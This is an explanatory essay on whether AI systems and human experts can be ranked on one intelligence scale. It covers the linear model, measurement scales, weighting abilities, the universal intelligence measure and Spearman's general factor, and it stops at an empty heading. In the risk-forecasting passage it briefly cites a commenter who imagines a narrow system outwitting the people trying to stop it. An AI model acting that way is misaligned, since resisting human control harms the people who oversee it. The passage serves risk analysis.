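# Comparing narrow and general intelligence: whether AI systems and human experts can be ranked on one scale

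## The single line from narrow AI to genius

People who write about artificial intelligence often rank minds and machines by intelligence and base forecasts on the ranking. The ranking is usually a single line, with small animals and simple programs at the low end, ordinary people somewhere along it, a genius such as Albert Einstein further on, and machines more intelligent than any person beyond him. A chess engine, a program that only plays chess, is hard to place on this line. The best engines beat every living person at chess, but no engine can hold a conversation, tie a shoelace or find its way home. A seven-year-old can do all three, so it is unclear whether the engine belongs above or below the child.

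An ability profile lists a system's scores on separate abilities without combining them. A chess engine's profile has one enormous score and nothing anywhere else, while a child's has a modest score almost everywhere. Researchers measure the abilities of AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so that different systems take the same test. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a third kind of profile. A language model learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. It handles far more tasks than a chess engine does, some of them better than nearly everyone, but it still does poorly on others that most adults find easy.

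Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well. The standard example is a chess engine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, add search engines, voice assistants and the software of self-driving cars, and note that a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move even with the board in view of its cameras. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that handles about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a person. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own* illustrates that range with an ordinary person who plays a variety of games, serves on a jury and plans for a retirement decades away.

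Definitions of AGI differ. Google DeepMind defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a stricter standard view, under which the system's behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks must be indistinguishable from a normal human's. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel does not define AGI by any human trait, and thinks researchers aim at the human level mostly because it gives them something concrete to test against. The meaning of superintelligence is more settled. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

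### The linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, and reject, what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the speed of progress, so someone who expects machine intelligence to explode can also hold this model. The model places a chess engine below a child because the engine can do little besides play chess. Mastery of chess was once considered a pinnacle of human intellect, as Bostrom has pointed out, and people came to rate it lower only after machines achieved it.

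In 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected AI to move up the line by becoming less narrow. He wrote that narrow AI already did its particular job at human level or better, often weighing thousands of variables at once. Engineers would refine their methods and combine several of them in one design, until machines, like people, had several ways of approaching each problem.

Bostrom starts from much the same observation (bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, chess programs at chess), but he describes a rise in general intellectual ability. In 2014 he judged the most advanced AI system to be far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of this ability. In his account, a machine later reaches rough parity with that baseline, then matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and may eventually attain "strong superintelligence",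 vastly beyond that combined total. This account draws on an argument that I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at intellectual work could design better machines than people can.

The best-known drawing of the line comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, first drew the scale as everyday life suggests it, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then drew the scale he thought correct, which starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein next to each other a little further along, and extends far to the right of them. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them,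 and that both differ far more from a chimpanzee in brain design. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit and told Yudkowsky that Einstein "should be way off on the right".

In a 2015 TED talk quoted in Haas (2015), *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*, Bostrom described AI moving along a similar line. He said AI would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, but would pass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". He compared AI progress to a train that does not stop at "Humanville Station".

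Yudkowsky's essay is about the distance between designs, while Bostrom's talk is about time. A short distance implies a short wait only if the effort of building AI corresponds to the distance between brains. The research group AI Impacts notes in *The range of human intelligence* that arguments of this kind sometimes infer a short wait from a short distance, and offers evidence that the human range is substantial compared with the range below it.

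Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports that it took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Progress in Go looks more like Bostrom's train, at least near the end. Go programs needed about twenty years to get from weaker than children to stronger than anyone, but they went from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 within about six months. Chess and Go are each a single game, and calendar time also depends on how many people work on a problem and how fast their computers improve. The chess record therefore cannot refute a claim about brain designs, but it is a good reason not to infer "a few moments later"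 from the drawing alone.

Kurzweil's line measures breadth, Bostrom's measures general ability, and Yudkowsky's measures distance between designs. These three quantities need not increase together. Yudkowsky himself doubts that minds fall on a single line. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he argues that humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, but that AIs form no such class, and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

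Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence cannot be plotted on a single line because it consists of many kinds of cognition, each with its own range. He therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He objects that Bostrom's graph represents intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness measured in decibels.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has a more limited objection. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she described five fallacies about AI progress, including one based on the assumption that a chess computer's kind of intelligence is continuous with a person's. If she is right, the widening Kurzweil describes is doubtful whether or not Kelly is right, because many programs like the chess engine need not add up to anything like the child's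 intelligence.

### Order, gaps and forecasts

The debate conflates three questions: whether anyone can rank different kinds of systems, whether anyone can measure the gaps between them, and whether forecasting risk requires either.

One profile clearly ranks above another when it is at least as high in every ability and higher in at least one. Neither the chess engine nor the child outranks the other in this way. One can still rank them on breadth, and even Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. Combining breadth and skill into one overall rank requires deciding how much each ability counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that every such choice is arbitrary.

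Whether a scale can measure gaps as well as order depends on its type. An ordinal scale gives only the order. A class list that places students first, second and third shows who did better, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But zero in Celsius is a convention, the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, which are no longer in a ratio of two to one. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios between its values are meaningful. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero and puts the two temperatures at about 293 and 283, so the warmer is about 3.5 per cent hotter.

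The scales also differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves their order. An interval scale allows only changes of the form *y* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, because these preserve the relative size of any two gaps. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such change, with *a* = 1.8 and *b* = 32. A ratio scale allows only *y* = *ax*, again with *a* positive.

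Exam marks usually don't form an interval scale, although they look like one. Suppose three students score 50, 60 and 90. The examiner then adds 30 marks' worth of questions that the second and third students can answer and the first cannot, so the totals become 50, 90 and 120. The order is the same, but the gap between the first two students has grown from 10 to 40 and is now larger than the gap between the second and third, although nobody has learned or forgotten anything. A mark of zero also doesn't mean that a student knows nothing, so a mark of 80 doesn't represent twice the knowledge of a mark of 40.

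The line of minds has the same problem. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses a made-up scale to explain how fast AI might advance, with a warning in capitals that IQ does not really work like this. Rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. If the distances between these scores are meaningful, they contradict Yudkowsky's drawing, because the village idiot is 30 points above the chimp and 140 below Einstein. Scores of 10, 30, 190, 195 and 200 would fit the same order equally well, but they would put the village idiot 160 points above the chimp and only 10 below Einstein.

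Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed only about the spacing between minds on the line; neither questioned their order. An ordinal scale can't settle that disagreement because it gives only the order. Yudkowsky proposed measuring the spacing by the distance between brain designs, but he gave no unit for that distance. A list of brain parts doesn't provide one, since mice, like humans, have a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

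Some measures do have a unit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, in the thread that contains *Did Hofstadter explain the remark*, suggested the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale on which all humans, from the village idiot to Einstein, score around +13 and a superintelligence could reach 50. That would justify the drawing, but another commenter in the thread objected that the quotient measures information processing, not intelligence. Somebody would have to show that the two go together.

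Claims about growth need a scale on which differences have sizes, and often a true zero as well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it has a linear ordering, but an ordering is not enough. Exponential growth means multiplication by the same factor in each period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the same history into 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is steady growth, and leaves every system in the same place in the order. On an ordinal scale, there is no fact about which description is right. The equation for the speed of improvement in Bostrom's book also requires differences in intelligence to have sizes, because it sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement.

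In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book, one commenter asked whether a more powerful computer is twice as smart because it computes twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some constant because it can predict the weather a few days further ahead. Both descriptions could fit the same machine. An earlier instalment, *Superintelligence 5*, used the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, and ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner, but it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of someone's thinking by ten would mean. Bostrom's milestone of matching all humanity combined requires some conversion between one very good thinker and billions of ordinary ones.

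A forecast of risk may not depend much on a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention a total score, and a machine far better than people at virtually everything that matters would rank above them under almost any reasonable scoring method. Another commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion went further and imagined a system with no general intelligence, only great skill in one area critical to civilisation, such as warfare or financial trading, and the ability to outwit the people who tried to stop it. Its position on the scale would have little effect on how dangerous it was. Forecasts of timing depend more on the scale, because when Bostrom allows only a few moments for AI to go from the level of the village idiot to that of Ed Witten, he is making a claim about the distance between them.

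## Combining unlike abilities into one number

Ranking a chess engine against a person requires combining several scores into one, and the method used can decide which comes first. Suppose an examiner marks a chess engine, a language model and a physicist out of 10 on chess, science exams and unfamiliar everyday problems, such as getting home after the last train has gone. The chess engine scores 10, 0 and 0, the language model 6, 9 and 4, and the physicist 5, 7 and 9.

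One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. No candidate here dominates another. The engine wins at chess and loses at everything else, while the model beats the physicist at chess and science but does worse on everyday problems. Mathematicians call dominance a partial order. It is consistent (if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C), but it leaves some pairs unranked. To rank every pair, the examiner has to decide how much each subject counts.

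| | Chess | Science exams | Everyday problems | Equal weights | Weights 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | Weights 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | **8.0** |
| Language model | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6.3 | **7.4** | 6.1 |
| Physicist | 5 | 7 | 9 | **7.0** | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Each candidate comes first under one of these three sets of weights. Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the examiner divides up the syllabus. If she splits chess into four papers (openings, middlegames, endgames and speed chess) and every candidate repeats its chess mark on all four, chess makes up four of the six papers. The engine then averages 6.7, the model 6.2 and the physicist 6.0. The ranking also depends on the units. If she keeps the original three papers but marks chess out of 100 and the others out of 10, the engine averages 33.3, the model 24.3 and the physicist 22.0.

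### Averages, geometric means and minimums

A plain average lets a strength in one subject make up fully for a weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, lets strengths offset weaknesses less. It gives the engine 0, the model 6 (because 6 × 9 × 4 = 216 = 6³) and the physicist about 6.8. The minimum uses only the lowest score, so strengths can't offset weaknesses at all, and it gives them 0, 4 and 5.

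These three methods give the same order here, but they can give different orders when a candidate improves unevenly. Suppose a new version of the model scores 10, 10 and 2. Its average rises from 6.3 to 7.3, which puts it ahead of the physicist, but its geometric mean falls from 6 to about 5.8 and its minimum falls from 4 to 2. Whether the new version has overtaken the physicist or become worse than the old one depends on how heavily a weakness should count.

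Each method also assumes something about the scale. The geometric mean ranks candidates the same way whether the examiner marks chess out of 10 or 100, because the change multiplies every candidate's product by ten. But it needs a true zero. If the examiner gives everyone one extra mark per subject, the old model has 7, 10 and 5, with a geometric mean of 7.05, and the new one has 11, 11 and 3, with a geometric mean of 7.13. The upgrade now raises the model's score instead of lowering it. The extra mark doesn't affect rankings by the plain average, but that method needs the same unit in every subject. The minimum needs only that a 4 in chess be comparable to a 4 in science.

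Dominance doesn't require even that, since it compares chess only with chess. Its ranking stays the same under any change to the marks that keeps the order within each subject. However, it may rank very few pairs.

### How often one system dominates another

How often one system beats another on every ability depends on whether the abilities are correlated. Take two systems at random and compare them on *n* abilities. If the abilities are independent and ties never happen, the first system has a one-in-two chance of winning each comparison, so it wins them all with probability (1/2)^*n*. The second system has the same chance, so the probability that either one wins every comparison is 2 × (1/2)^*n*, or 2^(1−*n*). That is 25 per cent for three abilities and 1 in 512, about 0.2 per cent, for ten.

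Now suppose that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no tendency to rise together, and a correlation of 1 means that a rise in one always comes with a proportional rise in the other. Suppose also that the scores are jointly normal, meaning that each score follows a bell curve and so does every weighted sum of them. The differences between two systems' scores then also correlate at 0.5.

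We can produce differences with exactly this pattern by drawing *n* + 1 independent numbers from the same bell curve, setting one aside, and subtracting it from each of the others. The differences are all positive only if the number set aside is the smallest of the *n* + 1, and all negative only if it is the largest. Each case has probability 1/(*n* + 1), so one system dominates the other with probability 2/(*n* + 1). For ten abilities that is about 18 per cent, more than ninety times the figure for independent abilities.

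Even so, more than four pairs in five remain unranked. Correlation helps weighted scores more, because it makes the choice of weights matter less. Under the same assumptions, with three abilities that vary equally, weights of 0.8/0.1/0.1 and equal weights put a random pair in the same order about 75 per cent of the time if the abilities are independent, about 85 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.5, and always at a correlation of 1.

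Only measurement can show how strongly abilities correlate among people or among AI models. A correlation within one group may not hold when comparing across groups. If people who are good at chess tend to be good at science, it doesn't follow that a chess engine is good at science.

### Whether every total is arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against a single score by considering how someone would calculate it. That person would list the types of cognitive task, decide how much each counts, measure a system on all of them and combine the results. They allow for a rule that, like the geometric mean, gives a low total to a system that fails badly at something important. But they argue that if Model X gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

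This is a good argument when the contest is close. The physicist ranks above the model only if five times the weight on everyday problems exceeds the weight on chess plus twice the weight on science. About 60 per cent of all possible sets of weights meet that condition, if every set counts equally, so a sensible person could rank either one first.

The engine's rank is much less sensitive to the choice of weights. It beats the model only if chess carries more than half the total weight, and the physicist only if chess carries more than 58 per cent. If chess carries less than half, the engine comes last regardless of the examiner's other decisions.

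One way to defend a rough ranking is to consider every set of weights that a reasonable person might accept, and to rank one system above another only where all those sets give the same order. The ranking is complete if only one set is acceptable, and reduces to dominance if every possible set is. Between these extremes, it orders some pairs and leaves the rest unranked.

Requiring most examiners to agree, rather than all, can produce rankings that form a cycle. Suppose a third of examiners care only about chess, a third only about science and a third only about everyday problems. In that order, system A scores 3, 1 and 2, system B scores 2, 3 and 1, and system C scores 1, 2 and 3. Two thirds of the examiners put A above B, two thirds put B above C, and two thirds put C above A.

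Requiring more than two thirds of the examiners to agree on each comparison would prevent this cycle. Any three groups of that size share at least one examiner, who would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is inconsistent. With *k* systems, the threshold rises to (*k* − 1)/*k*, so ranking many systems this way requires near-unanimous agreement.

The reply depends on the word "reasonable", and Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people judge by tasks that suit people. Language comes easily to humans, but they have a small working memory and reason poorly about abstract propositions. They can't detect electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in place. Their plans would fail almost at once in the deep sea, in the Earth's crust or in interstellar space. A dolphin's list of tasks would look different, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no unbiased way to choose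 between the lists.

However, most people who ask whether a machine is smarter than a physicist have some purpose in mind, such as doing physics or running a laboratory. That purpose limits which tasks count and how much weight each gets, and the weights need not apply to dolphins. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument shows that no precise total is uniquely correct, but not that every comparison changes with the weights. By their own account, the weights hardly affect the comparison of breadth between chess machines and people.

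### Better, worse, equal or on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang has shown why it is not quite right to call the unranked pairs roughly equal. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she discusses what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. If the examiner's model and physicist were exactly equal in overall intelligence, the slightest improvement to the physicist, such as an extra tenth of a mark in science, would put her ahead. But hardly anyone who was unable to rank the two before would now call her the more intelligent. So they were not exactly equal, although neither was ahead.

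A numerical score cannot represent this situation, because two numbers are either equal or one of them is larger.

Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation she calls parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a very bad painter, Talentlessi, who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Now imagine a row of painters, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

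Not everyone accepts a fourth relation. The philosopher John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. There may be no sharp point at which a painter becomes as creative as Mozart, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. The disagreement matters little for ranking machines. On both accounts, a single number is more precise than the comparison it stands for, but clear cases remain, such as Talentlessi ranking below Mozart.

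Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden study a related problem in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. A word like "healthy" is multidimensional because whether it applies depends on several things, such as blood pressure, eyesight and freedom from pain. "Intelligent" appears to be multidimensional too. D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat each dimension like a voter and borrow tools from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

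The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining voters' rankings, also applies to combining abilities. Suppose at least three candidates are ranked on each ability, with no information about the size of the gaps between them. Arrow sets two conditions for a rule that combines these rankings. A candidate who ranks above another on every ability must also rank above them overall, and the overall order of any two candidates must depend only on how those two are ordered on each ability. The only rules that meet both conditions and always produce a complete, consistent ranking are those in which the same single ability always determines the overall order.

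The theorem no longer applies if the examiner adds information about how the scores compare. A common unit permits the plain average, true zeros permit the geometric mean, and comparable levels permit the minimum. But she then has to justify these comparisons as well as the weights, for example by explaining why a point of chess is the same size as a point of science.

### Counting every possible task

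In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter try to avoid choosing which abilities to test. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and make the range as wide as they can by including every environment a computer could simulate.

In their framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best plan is always to guess one. If the coins turn out to be biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the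 guess.

Even within one environment, somebody has to decide how much weight to give early rewards relative to later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The quick agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000. Similarly, they say that whether a child, who knows less than an adult but learns quickly, is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time allowed.

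The measure itself is a weighted sum. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give it in essentially this form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so simple environments count far more than complex ones.

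Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. The objection has some force, because although preferring simple explanations may be a good strategy for an agent, weights based on simplicity give agents higher scores for using it whether or not the world is simple.

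The formula also leaves open the choice of reference machine. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on the language. Legg and Hutter use a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but there are infinitely many such machines. Switching from one to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can make one machine imitate the other. That difference may hardly matter to the length of a million-bit program, but each additional bit halves the weight, so switching machines can still change the weights substantially.

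If each of the examiner's three subjects is treated as a single environment, a difference of a few bits in program length can change the ranking. On a machine where the three programs are equally long, the subjects have equal weights and the physicist comes first. On a machine where the program for chess is three bits shorter than the other two, chess counts eight times as much as each of them, which gives exactly the weights 0.8/0.1/0.1, and the engine comes first. If instead the program for science exams is two bits shorter than the others, the model comes first, with 7.7 to the physicist's 7.0.

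Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much scores on the full measure can depend on the choice of reference machine. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed to maximise expected reward over all computable environments, weighted as in the measure. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it has the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Leike and Hutter proved that if the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

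The proofs rely on environments that Leike and Hutter call heaven, where the reward is always 1, and hell, where it is always 0. If an environment in which the first action sends the agent to heaven or hell has 99.9 per cent of the total weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever it can do elsewhere. AIXI gets the low score if the action it would take first leads to hell. An agent that does nothing can also be made to look brilliant, by giving most of the weight to an environment that sends agents to hell as soon as they do something.

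Dominance cannot provide a ranking here. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other when all computable environments count. If agent A does better than agent B in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. One can then write an environment that replays the events up to that point and permanently rewards B's choice and punishes A's. A does worse there, so it does not dominate B. A perfect chess player does not dominate a player who resigns on the first move, because some computable environment rewards resigning.

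Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and this is an important limit on the result. One might exclude such machines by allowing only those that an ordinary machine can imitate with a short program. To favour a complicated agent, a machine needs a description roughly as long as the agent's own, so the rule would exclude many of the worst cases. It might not exclude the machine that favours doing nothing, since "do nothing" is a very short program. Somebody would also still have to choose the ordinary machine, as Leike and Hutter point out. They describe an earlier attempt to find a natural machine by basing each machine's probability on how easily other machines could imitate it, but the calculation had no solution.

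The formula alone does not rank anything. Every sensible reference machine may still rank a physicist above a chess engine, just as every set of weights that gives chess less than half the total weight does. Nobody has proved this or has a test that could settle it directly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the measure's value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

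The numbers on the scale are also peculiar. Scoring very low takes as much ability as scoring very high. The lowest-scoring agent avoids reward as skilfully as AIXI seeks it. With a suitably symmetric choice of weights, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. Since every score is below 1, no agent can then be rated twice as intelligent as one that acts at random.

### Whether humans are general

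Legg and Hutter's measure includes a vast number of tasks that no human would think of setting. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks that people overrate their own generality because they never consider such tasks. On a podcast in December 2025, when he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he called general intelligence "complete BS". In remarks quoted by Fast Company (2025), he said that people are general across the problems they can imagine, but that there are many they cannot. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess, which he argued humans are bad at because they lack the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves.

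Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but claimed that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In response to the chess example, he said that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but called it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. LeCun answered, according to a report on Webull, that the disagreement was largely about words. He granted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could carry out any computation given unlimited resources, but said that it is very inefficient at most computations.

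Both men had in mind the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods of search and optimisation, but a similar result for prediction is easy to check by hand. Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. Each pair of first digits begins two of them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for exactly one of the two. Every strategy, whether "repeat the last digit" or "always say 0", therefore gets four of the eight right.

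The strategies tie here only because all eight sequences count equally. If sequences that continue their own pattern are more common, repeating the last digit wins. The theorem holds for one particular set of weights, in which a world of pure noise counts as much as any world with patterns. It rules out a learner that beats every other learner on every problem, but a learner could still do well on most of the problems that actually come up.

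A second calculation makes the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis more exact. A rule that takes ten yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no must cover 1,024 combinations of facts, so there are 2^1,024 such rules, a number with 309 digits. A patient person could learn any one of them from a table of 1,024 lines, as Hassabis's argument implies. With sixty facts, the table has about 10^18 lines. Someone reading one line per second would need more than 36 billion years to finish it, so for almost all of these rules, being able to learn them "in theory" has no practical use. The rules people do learn have patterns that make the table unnecessary.

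Neither man's standard helps much with ranking. If generality means the power to compute anything with unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop is as general as a brain. Hassabis's stronger claim about learning still ignores how long the learning takes. Every finite system scores almost zero if generality means mastering a large share of all possible problems. The child from the opening comparison is more general than the chess engine only relative to some list of tasks between these extremes, which someone has to choose.

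### Learning speed instead of generality

LeCun and three co-authors have since proposed replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence as the goal of AI research. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) defines it as the capacity to adapt and outperform humans at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks they can't. The paper proposes measuring it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

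They reach this proposal by rejecting most existing definitions of AGI. They consider definitions that require a machine to match an educated adult inconsistent, because such definitions treat humans, who are specialised, as general. Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and it is not especially hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They say definitions that require machines to outperform people at most economically valuable work are impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

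Their objection to Legg and Hutter is that no system with finite resources could perform strongly in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter did not set a pass mark, and a scale can be useful even if nobody reaches the top. Leike and Hutter also show that agents a computer can run could, in principle, come arbitrarily close to the top score by memorising what AIXI would do in the early rounds.

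Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will outperform generalists. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each, so they think the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. If all systems had the same budget and the tasks had nothing in common, no system could dominate another, because anything it gained on one task it would lose on another. But budgets differ and tasks often have something in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. How far specialists outperform generalists is therefore an empirical question that the no-free-lunch theorem can't settle.

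The new definition avoids one difficulty, because a system that can learn to exceed humans at every human task will, once it has learned them, rank above humans on those tasks however they are weighted. For systems that fall short of this, which account for most of the interesting comparisons, measuring the speed of learning brings back the problem of combining unlike abilities. Suppose one system learns chess in 1 hour and cooking in 100, while another needs 10 hours for each. The first averages 50.5 hours per skill and the second averages 10, so the second looks about five times quicker. If we average their speeds instead, the first learns 0.505 skills per hour (1 for chess and 0.01 for cooking) and the second learns 0.1, so the first looks about five times quicker. The two systems tie if we use the geometric mean of either their times or their speeds.

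A combined score also depends on which skills are counted. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", to exclude an endless supply of useless ones. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions of utility but don't choose between them, because they consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But the choice can change a ranking. Learning to fold proteins may count for far more than learning to fold laundry if utility means economic value, while people who do their own laundry might vote for the opposite order.

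## The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call this perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. This result is the main reason for thinking that a single number can summarise a person's abilities, but it is easy to read too much into it.

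To see how a correlation is calculated, suppose four pupils score 2, 4, 6 and 8 in maths and, in the same order, 3, 1, 7 and 5 in French. The averages are 5 and 4, so the pupils' distances from the average are −3, −1, 1 and 3 in maths and −1, −3, 3 and 1 in French. Multiplying each pupil's two distances and adding the results gives 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12. Squaring the distances and adding them gives 20 in each subject. The correlation is 12 / √(20 × 20), or 0.6. The division removes the units, so the correlation is the same whether the examiner marks out of 10 or 100.

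Correlations of this size allow many exceptions. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and the scores are jointly normal, someone who is above average on one has a two-in-three chance of being above average on the other.

### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to build a theory on this pattern. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared boys' exam results at a preparatory school with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical notes apart. His main results come from only 22 boys, all of whom took music lessons.

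| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| *Loading on general factor* | *0.96* | *0.88* | *0.80* | *0.75* | *0.67* | *0.65* |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Spearman thought the true correlations were higher still, because measurement error lowers the observed ones. He tested his correction for this error on a man and a woman who fired at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Because they aimed at the same bands, the corrected correlation should be 1. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52, since neither was a perfect shot. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's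 at 0.36, so the corrected correlation is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1.

For the boys, the same formula gave a correlation of 1.04 between what the school subjects had in common and what pitch and music had in common. No true correlation can exceed 1, so this figure shows that such corrections can overshoot. A second method gave 0.96, and Spearman took the mean of the two, exactly 1. He concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The wording in brackets allowed for a group of functions, which several of his critics later proposed.

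### Extracting the factor

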